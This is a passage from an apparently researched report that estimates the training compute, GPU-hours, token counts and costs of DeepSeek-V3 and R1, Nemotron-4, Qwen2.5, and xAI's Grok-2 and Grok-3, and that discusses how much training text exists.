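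The last row makes DeepSeek look slightly better than it should, because Meta's average includes time lost to interruptions and DeepSeek's apparently doesn't. But speeds during active training are also close, at 380 to 430 TFLOP/s for Meta and 385 to 432 for DeepSeek, with attention included. Counting attention also narrows the gap in operations per token. Zhao and colleagues put Llama at 2,448 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, 9.8 times V3's 250 billion.

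V3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B despite using fewer operations in training. DeepSeek reported an MMLU score of 88.5 percent for V3, and Meta reported 87.3 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, a difference too small to rank them. Epoch AI compares V3 with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which took about twice as much compute and did markedly worse on benchmarks. It credits DeepSeek's better architecture and perhaps better data, though outsiders know less about the data.

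### How each token finds its experts

V3 has 61 layers. Each layer after the first three has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 "routed" experts, which are small networks that each specialise to some degree. For each token, the layer computes a score for every routed expert, sends the token to eight of them and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

Each expert has about 44 million parameters. With 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers, they total about 654 billion parameters, nearly the whole model. Each token uses only eight of the 256 in each layer, or about 20 billion parameters in all. The shared experts, attention and everything else add another 17 billion.

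This design saves arithmetic but makes the work harder to spread evenly across GPUs. If too many tokens choose the same expert, the GPU that holds it falls behind and the others wait. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, which can make the model worse if it is too strong. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler correction, an adjustable bias added to each expert's score and used only for choosing experts. After every step, it lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underloaded ones.

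The traffic is a bigger problem. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so most tokens have to travel to other GPUs and back in every layer. Epoch AI estimated how long this would take if nothing were done about it. Between layers, each token is a list of 7,168 two-byte numbers, and eight copies have to go out in each of 58 layers. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 10^20 bytes. With 2,048 GPUs each receiving 50 gigabytes a second, the outward trips of the forward pass alone would take more than 11 days. The return trips and the backward pass could push the total past the 54 days the whole run took.

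DeepSeek similarly reports that communication took about as long as computation. To reduce the delay, it sent each token to at most four servers. Within a server, where the links are faster even on an H800, the GPUs passed tokens to each other. DeepSeek also arranged the work so that each GPU computed on one batch of tokens while another batch was in transit. This used 20 of the 132 processing units in each GPU to move data, leaving fewer for computation.

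Epoch AI concluded that the run had cost surprisingly much, given how few operations it needed. Network traffic between GPUs explains a good part of the extra cost.

### What FP8 added

Besides speeding up the arithmetic, FP8 halves the memory and traffic for the numbers it applies to.

Eight-bit numbers cover only a narrow range, so training programs scale values to fit. If a large group shares one scale, a single unusually large value can push the rest towards zero. DeepSeek used small groups instead, scaling the values passing through the model 128 at a time and the parameters in blocks of 128 by 128. It also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 percent, so DeepSeek had the chip move its running totals to more precise storage after every 128 products.

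Before training V3 with FP8, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with about 16 and 230 billion parameters, in both FP8 and BF16 on roughly a trillion tokens. The prediction errors in the two formats differed by less than 0.25 percent.

It is hard to say how much time FP8 saved on V3. In NVIDIA's benchmark on a dense model of Llama's size, FP8 made training 1.6 times as fast. If V3 gained as much, the run would have taken about 4.3 million GPU-hours in BF16, still only a seventh of Meta's total. So the mixture of experts accounts for most of the saving, and FP8 roughly made up for the speed lost to the mixture of experts. DeepSeek may have been the first to publish a very large model trained in FP8, but Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek Debates* that leading American labs had already been using it for some time.

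### The dispute of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. DeepSeek's low costs made news worldwide, and investors sold technology shares, according to CTV News. Many people took $5.6 million to be the cost of developing a leading AI model, while others thought the figure was a lie.

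On 31 January, Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published the most detailed criticism of the $5.6 million figure. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. They called the $6 million headline "wrong" and compared it to presenting the cost of one part on a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

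Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article by a researcher who trains open models, had made much the same objection earlier in the month. It did not dispute the GPU-hours but criticized treating the rental price of the last run as the cost of the model. A correction to the article notes that DeepSeek itself had warned against doing so.

| Amount | What it covers | Who gave it |
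|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Renting 2,048 GPUs for about 57 days | DeepSeek |
| Over $500 million | Investment in GPUs | SemiAnalysis |
| $1.6 billion | Servers for the whole fleet | SemiAnalysis |
| $944 million | Operating those servers | SemiAnalysis |
| About $500 million | One year of DeepSeek's operations | Interconnects |

These amounts don't contradict each other. A fleet of 50,000 GPUs provides 438 million GPU-hours a year, and the V3 run would have used 0.6 percent of that. Patel and colleagues describe a fleet spread across several locations and used for trading, research and serving users as well as training. The fleet's size is not evidence that DeepSeek used more than 2,048 GPUs for V3. Zhao and colleagues write that their network could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that regulation kept the number to just over two thousand.

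Anyone can download the model and count its active parameters, but outsiders can't directly check the tokens or GPU-hours DeepSeek reported. Still, substantial underreporting would imply an implausible token count or chip speed. If the run had used ten times the reported GPU-hours, DeepSeek would have had to train on 148 trillion tokens, over four times as many as it reports for its largest 2026 model, or run its chips at a tenth of the speed its reported figures imply. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and thought the GPU-hours were, if anything, high for such a model.

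The rate of $2 per GPU-hour is also reasonable. Interconnects uses a market price of $30,000 for an H100, so 2,048 of them would cost $61 million. If they last four years, 57 days of use would account for $2.4 million of that, before electricity, networking and buildings. A rental price of $5.6 million leaves a reasonable amount to cover those other costs.

The evidence for the fleet is weaker. Patel and colleagues only say what they believe its size to be, and Interconnects cites a lower range, equivalent to 20,000 to 50,000 of the older A100s. According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, SemiAnalysis counted 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. The $1.6 billion is for all 60,000 GPUs, of which 50,000 are Hoppers. The H20 is a later export version with much less computing power, and Patel and colleagues mention H20s that were still on order. Alexandr Wang, then head of the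 data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise online suspects that he confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation, which would inflate the count of H100s fivefold.

The critics were right that the price leaves out a lot, including the FP8 tests. The larger test model resembled DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, so training it on a trillion tokens in each format took about 2.5×10^23 FLOP. That single experiment used 8 percent as much compute as V3. Interconnects guesses that pretraining experiments took two to four times as much compute as the reported run, which would add $11 million to $22 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Its author had fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the post-training recipe for one release, Tülu 3.

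$5.6 million is a sound estimate of the cost of repeating the run for someone who already has the design, data and software and can rent a cluster. Neither it nor the $1.6 billion is an estimate of what DeepSeek spent to develop V3. The larger figure includes servers that also did other work and would remain in use after V3.

### What R1 cost

DeepSeek's first paper on R1 gave no GPU-hours. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek deliberately left them out because they would have revealed a larger GPU fleet than its story implied. Epoch AI estimated the cost at about $1 million, based on the paper's charts.

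DeepSeek published the figures in September 2025, with a peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*. The updated *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 512 H800s for 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental first version, and for roughly 80 hours to train R1 itself. Another 5,000 GPU-hours went into creating examples for fine-tuning. Together that is about 147,000 GPU-hours, and at $2 each it makes the $294,000 that newspapers reported. (DeepSeek also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", which would be 96. The difference is worth some $16,000.)

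If these figures are right, R1 took about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as V3 and needed no hidden fleet of GPUs. Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times too high, most likely because it assumed too many tokens. It assumed 8,000 updates of reinforcement learning, each with 1,024 questions, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, which makes 2.1 trillion tokens and about 6×10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero alone. At the speed of V3's pretraining, the GPUs could have done at most about 1.3×10^23 FLOP in the published hours. Epoch AI had taken the numbers of questions and answers from an earlier DeepSeek paper and had warned that they were its greatest source of uncertainty.

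The $294,000 figure for R1 has the same limits as the $5.6 million figure, and it also leaves out the cost of V3, the model R1 is built on, and of preparatory tests on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* did add the base model, but described the $6 million as what DeepSeek "spent to make" it, an interpretation DeepSeek had ruled out. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives estimates for V3 that range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars because they cover different things.

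### DeepSeek's 2026 models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two successors. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the six-operation rule, its training took 9.7×10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3 but a quarter as much as Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, took 2.5×10^24 FLOP, less than V3.

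The V3 report opened with a table of GPU-hours and prices, but the V4 report's introduction has none. At V3's speed per GPU, pretraining V4-Pro would take 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost $16 million at $2 an hour. This estimate is rough, since newer chips would be faster and DeepSeek has tested parts of its software on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. It also leaves out post-training, which has become more elaborate. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

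V4.1-Flash followed in September 2026 with 552 billion total parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026). Estimating its training compute would require the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

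## Qwen2.5 and Nemotron-4: how many tokens the 2024 models read

Llama 3.1 405B used more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models trained on nearly the same number of tokens. Two other documented models of 2024 differ in both compute and tokens. Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in June after training it on 9 trillion tokens, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B in September after training it on 18 trillion. Qwen2.5-72B used less than half the compute of Nemotron-4, despite training on twice as many tokens, because it has about a fifth as many parameters.

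### The two runs

Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a dense model with 341 billion parameters. Its training took 1.8×10^25 FLOP by the six-operation rule, about half as much as Llama 3.1 405B's. Nvidia started on 1,536 H100s and added more as it raised the number of tokens per training step.

| GPUs | Tokens read | Tokens per step | Seconds per step | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
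| 1,536 | 0.2 trillion | 3.1 million | 10.3 | 42.4% |
| 3,072 | 0.2 trillion | 6.3 million | 10.3 | 42.3% |
| 6,144 | 7.6 trillion | 9.4 million | 8.0 | 41.0% |

These stages cover the first 8 trillion tokens. The step times imply that they took about 86 days, and at the last stage's speed the ninth trillion would have taken another 10 days. The total is 96 days and 13.0 million GPU-hours, excluding any time lost to crashes. On 6,144 GPUs, the six-operation rule gives 393 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 40 percent of BF16 peak. This is one percentage point below the reported utilisation, and attention accounts for the difference.

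Nvidia chose the model's size so that one server with eight H100s could run it in FP8. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 341 of the server's 640 gigabytes of memory, but at two bytes it would need 682 gigabytes and would not fit.

Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model sizes and the token count but not the number of GPUs. At six operations per parameter per token, training the 72.7-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens took about 7.9×10^24 FLOP. Meta averaged about 250 TFLOP/s per H100 when training its 70B model and about 341 when training its 405B model. At those speeds, Qwen2.5-72B would have taken between 6 and 9 million H100-hours, but Alibaba has not disclosed which chips it used.

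Nemotron-4 used about six times as much training compute as Qwen2-72B, Alibaba's previous model, but wasn't clearly better. NVIDIA lists MMLU scores of 81.1 percent for Nemotron-4 before post-training and 84.2 percent for Qwen2-72B, though Nemotron-4 did better on tests of commonsense reasoning. The Qwen Team describes Qwen2.5-72B as competitive with Llama 3.1 405B, which used nearly five times as much compute as Qwen2.5-72B.

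### Tokens per parameter

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 341 billion | 9 trillion | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 250 |
| Nemotron-4 15B | 15.7 billion | 8 trillion | 510 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
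| DeepSeek-V3, active | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| DeepSeek-V3, total | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 |

Among the dense models, the largest have 51 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the token counts differ by little more than a factor of two. Developers tended to assemble one large collection of text and train models of very different sizes on it. According to the *Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report* (2024), Nvidia trained the 15B model on its whole dataset of 8 trillion tokens, using 3,072 H100s. It then used the same blend of text for a model 22 times as large. The number of tokens per parameter fell from 510 to 26, mostly because the model grew.

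DeepSeek-V3 has two ratios of training tokens to parameters because each token uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, but all of them can store what the model learns. V3 trained on 20 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends for 37 billion parameters, but close to the number it recommends for 671 billion. The rule applies only loosely to mixture-of-experts models like V3.

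Epoch AI found that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, reaching about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio in recent models. Part of that growth comes from the switch to mixture-of-experts models rather than from larger datasets.

### Why small models train for so long

Developers overtrain small models because they are cheaper to serve, but the extra training takes compute too. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, combined the two costs:

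total compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × served tokens

Served tokens include both what users send and what the model generates. Each takes two operations per parameter, compared with six for a training token, because serving needs only the forward pass. Sardana and colleagues held model quality constant and looked for the model size and number of training tokens that minimized the total compute for training and serving.

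Under the formula for prediction error from the first section, with the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, a model half the compute-optimal size needs about 2.5 times as many tokens to reach the same error. This raises its training compute by 26 percent and its ratio from 20 tokens per parameter to about 100. But the smaller model uses half as much compute for each token it serves. It therefore uses less compute for training and serving combined once it has served about 1.6 times as many tokens as the larger model would have trained on.

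For a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, a developer would recover the extra training compute after serving 3.2 trillion tokens. OpenAI reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024 across all its models. At that volume, it would take less than a month.

Shrinking the model further quickly increases the compute needed to train it. A model a quarter of the compute-optimal size needs 18 times as many tokens and 4.6 times as much training compute. Below about a seventh of the compute-optimal size, no amount of text is enough, according to the formula.

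Sardana and colleagues consider a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Using Hoffmann's original fit, they find that training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead saves 17 percent of the total compute. With Besiroglu's corrected exponents and 20 tokens per parameter as the starting point, the saving is about 28 percent. Sardana and colleagues also recommend replacing a 30-billion-parameter model that serves 10 trillion tokens with a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the text, which saves 28 percent by their own figures. All these calculations assume that the developer can predict demand before training begins, which is difficult for a new product.

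Sardana and colleagues also tested whether small models keep learning for that long. They trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters, without repeating any text. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones at the highest ratios tested, which were at most 1,000. But progress was slower than the usual formula predicts. Including the longest runs in the fit flattened the curves, so a formula fitted at ordinary ratios overstates the benefit of heavy overtraining. The estimates above for half- and quarter-size models are probably optimistic for the same reason.

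Meta gives much the same justification in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* for training its smaller models far past the compute-optimal point. They then perform better than compute-optimal models that take as much compute to run. At the 8B model's ratio of tokens to parameters, the 405B model would have needed 760 trillion tokens and 49 times as much training compute.

### What a token count leaves out

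The six-operation rule uses the number of tokens, regardless of how much text each one contains, so the published count is enough for estimating compute. The count is a much less reliable measure of how much text a model was trained on.

Token counts depend partly on the tokenizer. Llama 3.1's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on English text, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. If all of Llama 3.1's training text had been English, its 15.6 trillion tokens would have been about 19.4 trillion with Llama 2's tokenizer. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a tokenizer that can turn common phrases such as "of the" into one token. Motif estimates that its 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of four other recent tokenizers.

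Those four are close on English, at 4.51 to 4.73 bytes per token, but the gaps can be much wider in other languages. The *Megrez-Omni Technical Report* (2025) reports that a token holds 1.87 bytes of Chinese text with Llama 2's tokenizer and 5.02 with Megrez's own. A common Chinese character takes three bytes, so Llama 2's tokenizer needs about 1.6 tokens for each one and Megrez's needs 0.6. The type of text also matters. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that for most models, a token holds almost ten times as many characters of code or essays as of emojis. Token counts of mostly English text are fairly comparable across current tokenizers, but the Qwen Team doesn't publish how much of its 18 trillion tokens is Chinese.

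Token counts also include repeated text each time the model reads it. Nvidia drew most of Nemotron-4's ninth trillion tokens from text the model had already seen, giving more weight to the better sources, and added a small number of question-and-answer examples. The 9 trillion tokens therefore contain little more than 8 trillion tokens of distinct text, and less if the first 8 trillion included repeats. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar reuse in a South Korean model, whose training began with 10 trillion tokens and continued with another trillion from a stricter selection of the same text.

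A dataset can also be larger than the amount of data used to train a model. The first training stage for A.X K2, another South Korean model, was scheduled to use about 8 trillion tokens, but the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that training used only the first 6.4 trillion. Using the planned figure would overestimate that stage's compute by a quarter.

The Qwen Team used Qwen2-72B and a mathematical version of it to generate some of Qwen2.5's training text on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and used other models to discard the weaker output. It doesn't disclose how many of Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens are synthetic, so the increase from Qwen2's 7 trillion doesn't show how much more human writing Alibaba found.

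A smaller dataset can be better than a larger one if it is more carefully filtered. For Qwen2, Alibaba had a set of 12 trillion tokens and a higher-quality set of 7 trillion. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the team doubted whether more text would help, so it used the 7 trillion for its larger models. Only the smallest dense model, with half a billion parameters, was trained on all 12 trillion. For Qwen2.5, the team used Qwen2 models to judge the quality of text, and says this helped it keep more good text and remove more bad text. It also reduced the share of web text from online shops, social media and entertainment and increased the share from science and technology.

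Token counts from different developers can't be added together, because developers may train on the same text. For example, about 70 percent of Motif 3's training text comes from collections that Nvidia has published and that any other company can use.

Developers disclose token counts far more often than the details needed to interpret them. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 downloadable models or groups of models. It gave 37 credit for disclosing data size, but only three for the mix of subjects and two for the mix of languages. Only two met its standard for reporting the compute of the final run, partly because some developers gave GPU-hours without saying which stages they covered. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) found that one of 40 sampled reports disclosed the data mix, token count and compute.

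### How much text there is

Most estimates of the supply of text go back to Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*. In a later revision, they estimated the size of the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, as of 2024:

tokens ≈ web pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages and used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to estimate that an average page holds 7,000 bytes of text. At four bytes per token, the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. Each input is uncertain, so they ran simulations over the plausible ranges and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the number of pages, which could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

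As a check, they estimated how much text people upload to the internet each year and added up the yearly amounts. The total was 3,100 trillion tokens, which is an upper bound for the indexed web because it includes private messages and closed platforms. They estimated Common Crawl alone at 130 trillion tokens. Elsewhere, Epoch AI says Common Crawl has "hundreds of trillions of words" before filtering, perhaps because that figure includes more duplicates.

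Villalobos and colleagues concluded from filtering experiments that developers could train on 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. Those shares of the median come to 51 to 204 trillion tokens. The largest disclosed datasets of 2024, at 15 to 18 trillion tokens, equaled 7 to 35 percent of that amount. The comparison is loose because those datasets also contained synthetic text and material from outside the web.

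Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training on the same text several times can be worth as much as having three to five times more text. After also accounting for the text lost to filtering, they put the effective stock at around 400 trillion tokens. They projected that a single training run would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date forward by about a year.

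Their projection relied partly on past growth, in which the largest datasets became 2.4 times bigger each year. From the baseline of 10 trillion tokens they used for 2024, that trend leads to 58 trillion in 2026. From Llama 3's 15 trillion, it leads to 86 trillion. Developers have disclosed smaller numbers:

| Model | Year | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 2025 | about 40 trillion | 2,400 |
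| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 36 trillion | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 480 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | 2025 | 14 trillion | 440 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 trillion | 2,500 |
| Beam (Reflection) | 2026 | 23.8 trillion | 1,000 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 950 |

Llama 4 Scout's count includes images as well as text. Solar Open 2 trained on about 12 trillion tokens and A.X K2 on about 8 trillion, both fewer than Llama 3 in 2024. The largest disclosed counts have roughly doubled in two years, but the ratios in the last column have risen much more because developers now use so few active parameters.

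This is weak evidence that text is running short. The developers of the most capable closed models don't publish token counts and may be using far more. Developers of open models could also have stopped at 30 or 40 trillion tokens because better filtering, synthetic text or reinforcement learning improved their models more for the same compute. Synthetic text doesn't depend on what people have written. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's reported output in 2024 came to 36.5 trillion words a year, more than all the text in any dataset in the table. They found that the evidence for training on such text was best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and mixed elsewhere.

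## Grok-2 and Grok-3: xAI's cluster of 100,000 GPUs

Meta, DeepSeek, Nvidia and Alibaba published how many tokens their models were trained on. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, gave no token or parameter counts when it released Grok-2 in August 2024 and Grok-3 in February 2025, but it said a lot about its hardware. Grok-3 belongs with the 2024 runs because its pretraining ended in early January 2025, according to Junge's *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, a set of notes on the launch video.

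Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2 took 3.0×10^25 FLOP to train, somewhat less than Llama 3.1 405B, and that Grok-3 took 4.6×10^26, twelve times as much as Llama. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI labels both estimates "high-precision", as it does Llama's, although Meta published the inputs for its run and xAI didn't. Depending on how one reads xAI's statements, Grok-3 could have taken between about 1×10^26 and 5×10^26 FLOP. A figure near 3×10^26 fits the statements best.

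### Colossus

xAI trained Grok-3 in Memphis, Tennessee, in a former Electrolux factory that it filled with GPUs and named Colossus. Builders had quoted 18 to 24 months for a new data centre, writes Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’*. On 2 September 2024, Musk announced that 100,000 H100s had come online that weekend, 122 days after work began, as Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, reported.

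The GPUs came online in stages. Musk had already said on 22 July that the cluster was training its first model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk promises "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December"* (2024). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reconstructs the site's growth from satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, weighting each chip by its speed relative to an H100.

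| Date | H100-equivalents | Power for the computers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 | 35 MW |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| June 2026 | 276,000 | 340 MW |

The grid initially supplied far less power than the cluster needed. Lockwood, who keeps notes on large computing clusters, puts the site's supply in July 2024 at 8 MW, from a substation that could deliver 50 MW at most. Buntz gives the initial supply as 15 MW. xAI requested another 100 MW and meanwhile ran portable gas generators. It also rented a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States and used Tesla's large Megapack batteries to absorb the swings in power demand that training causes.

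According to Epoch AI, each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. The 50 MW substation could therefore have powered about 36,000 H100s, with nothing left for cooling. In the autumn of 2024, the number of GPUs that could run at once depended on the generators, so the 100,000 figure is better read as the number installed than as the number running every day.

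### How many GPUs trained Grok-2

xAI trained Grok-2 before Colossus was ready, on H100s that it rented from the cloud company Oracle. Reports of how many it used differ by a factor of three or more. The last column of the table shows how long each number of GPUs would need for Epoch AI's 3.0×10^25 FLOP in BF16 at 40 percent utilisation.

| H100s | Origin of the figure | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
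| 24,000 | Leased from Oracle, according to The Decoder in July 2024 | 37 |
| 20,000 | Musk in an interview before the release | 44 |
| 15,000 | Hetzner in September 2024, without a source | 59 |
| 8,000 | xAI at the launch of Grok-3 | 110 |
| 6,500 | Musk's "effective" number at the same launch | 135 |

The figure of 20,000 H100s comes from a conversation between Musk and Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Data Center Dynamics reported it as the number needed to train Grok-2, which could describe either a plan or a run in progress. The 24,000 figure is the number of GPUs covered by a lease.

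In Business Today's *The Birth of Grok-3*, a loose and rather dramatised account of the launch, an xAI engineer recalls that cooling and power problems kept the team from running more than about 8,000 GPUs at a time. Musk then put the effective number at 6,500, because the GPUs ran at 80 percent efficiency. The 80 percent probably means the share of time or of GPUs that was usable. It can't be utilisation in the usual sense, since no large run gets near that level.

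These reports can all be true if xAI leased 24,000 GPUs, intended to train on 20,000 and kept 8,000 working together. For the chip-time formula, 8,000 is the right number because it describes the run itself and comes from the people who ran it. It is also consistent with the timeline. The Decoder described Grok-2 as being in fine-tuning and debugging on 10 July, so a 110-day pretraining run would have had to begin by late March.

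But a 50-day run would be just as consistent with the dates, and would have used less than half the compute. Determining the size of Grok-2's run requires its duration as well as the GPU count.

### A check from the released parameters

xAI later let anyone download Grok-2, which makes a second estimate possible. xAI's *Grok 2*, the page that accompanies the download, describes it as a model "trained and used at xAI in 2024" and gives no parameter count. The files can be measured, though. kimjohn, in *Parameter Scale of Grok-2*, a post on the site that hosts them, added up the matrices and found about 270 billion parameters, of which 115 billion are active.

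Grok-2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 layers. Each layer has eight experts and sends every token to two of them. These two experts account for about 52 billion active parameters across all layers, and a shared network in each layer, which processes every token, adds another 52 billion. Attention and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back make up the rest. kimjohn's breakdown has an arithmetic error in the line for attention, but correcting it changes neither rounded total. At two bytes per parameter, 270 billion parameters take up 540 gigabytes, close to the roughly 500 gigabytes xAI gives for the download.

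At six FLOP per active parameter per token, 3.0×10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model with 115 billion active parameters on 43 trillion tokens. That is a lot for early 2024, since the largest count disclosed that year was 18 trillion, for Qwen2.5-72B. If Grok-2 was also trained on 18 trillion tokens, its training took only 1.2×10^25 FLOP, or about 45 days on 8,000 H100s.

xAI could have repeated its text several times, or trained on many images, and reached 43 trillion tokens that way. There is also some doubt about which version it released. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* notes that Musk called it Grok 2.5. Still, the parameter count is the only hard number available for this run, and it suggests that Epoch AI's estimate is more likely too high than too low. A label of "high-precision" seems generous for an estimate that depends on such an unusual token count.

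### Ten times Grok-2, or fifteen

Musk announced that Grok-3 had finished pretraining with "10X more compute than Grok 2" (quoted in Shilov, *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*). Ten times Epoch AI's figure for Grok-2 is 3.0×10^26 FLOP, a third less than Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3.

At the launch in February 2025, xAI's researchers said Grok-3 had used 10 to 15 times the compute of Grok-2, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models differ by a factor of 15.3, close to the top of that range. xAI's release post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), instead gives "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models" without naming those models.

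| Reading | Grok-3's compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10 × Grok-2, if Grok-2 read 18 trillion tokens | 1.2×10^26 |
| 15 × Grok-2, on the same assumption | 1.9×10^26 |
| 10 × GPT-4, using Epoch AI's estimate | 2.1×10^26 |
| 10 × Grok-2, using Epoch AI's estimate | 3.0×10^26 |
| 10 × Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^26 |
| 15 × Grok-2, using Epoch AI's estimate | 4.5×10^26 |

The factor of 15 may compare numbers of GPUs rather than compute. Colossus had 100,000 GPUs, which is 15.4 times the 6,500 effective GPUs Musk gave for Grok-2. If Musk and the engineers meant that ratio, the difference in compute would also depend on how long each run lasted. Musk's earlier statement is better evidence because it was explicitly about pretraining compute.

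The chip-time formula provides a partly independent check. At 40 percent utilisation in BF16, 100,000 H100s do 3.4×10^24 FLOP a day, so they need 88 days for 3.0×10^26 FLOP and 135 days for 4.6×10^26. xAI had about 125 days between 2 September and early January. The smaller figure fits, with five weeks left for crashes, restarts and a slow start. The larger one would overrun by about ten days even if every GPU ran throughout, although any training xAI did on the partly built cluster in July and August could make up most of the difference. At the 35 percent utilisation that Meta averaged on Llama, including lost time, the larger figure would take 154 days.

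The difference between the two estimates could be due to the number format, which xAI's release post doesn't mention. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s do 4.6×10^26 FLOP in FP8 at 30 percent of peak, which matches Epoch AI's figure, but only 3.1×10^26 in BF16 at 40 percent of peak.

Epoch AI says it based its estimate on training time, available hardware, and published material and statements from xAI and Musk. It probably assumed a faster training speed than BF16 at 40 percent utilization. At that utilization in BF16, Grok-3's 4.6×10^26 FLOP would take 323 million H100-hours, but Epoch AI's figure for the later Grok 4, scaled up from Grok-3, is only 246 million. Alongside the Grok 4 figure, Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements "are often vague" and that its own figures for compute and GPU-hours are quite uncertain.

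*Grok 3 Scales Up* noted that xAI had disclosed nothing about Grok-3's architecture, parameter count or training data at launch, so its training compute can't be estimated by counting operations. Musk later told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That implies 3 trillion for Grok-3, presumably in total. Even if all of them were active, a run of 3.0×10^26 FLOP would have covered 17 trillion tokens. If 43 percent were active, as in Grok-2, the same run would have covered 39 trillion tokens, and a run of 4.6×10^26 FLOP would have covered 60 trillion. The lower compute estimate again requires a less surprising amount of text, but only if Grok-3's architecture resembles Grok-2's.

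### What the size of the cluster leaves open

Many accounts of Grok-3 use a larger figure, 200,000 GPUs. *Grok 3 Scales Up* includes them in the training hardware, and Buntz also links them to Grok-3. Running 200,000 H100s in BF16 at 40 percent utilization from 2 September to the mid-February launch would have produced 1.1×10^27 FLOP, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate and nearly four times the figure implied by Musk's statement.

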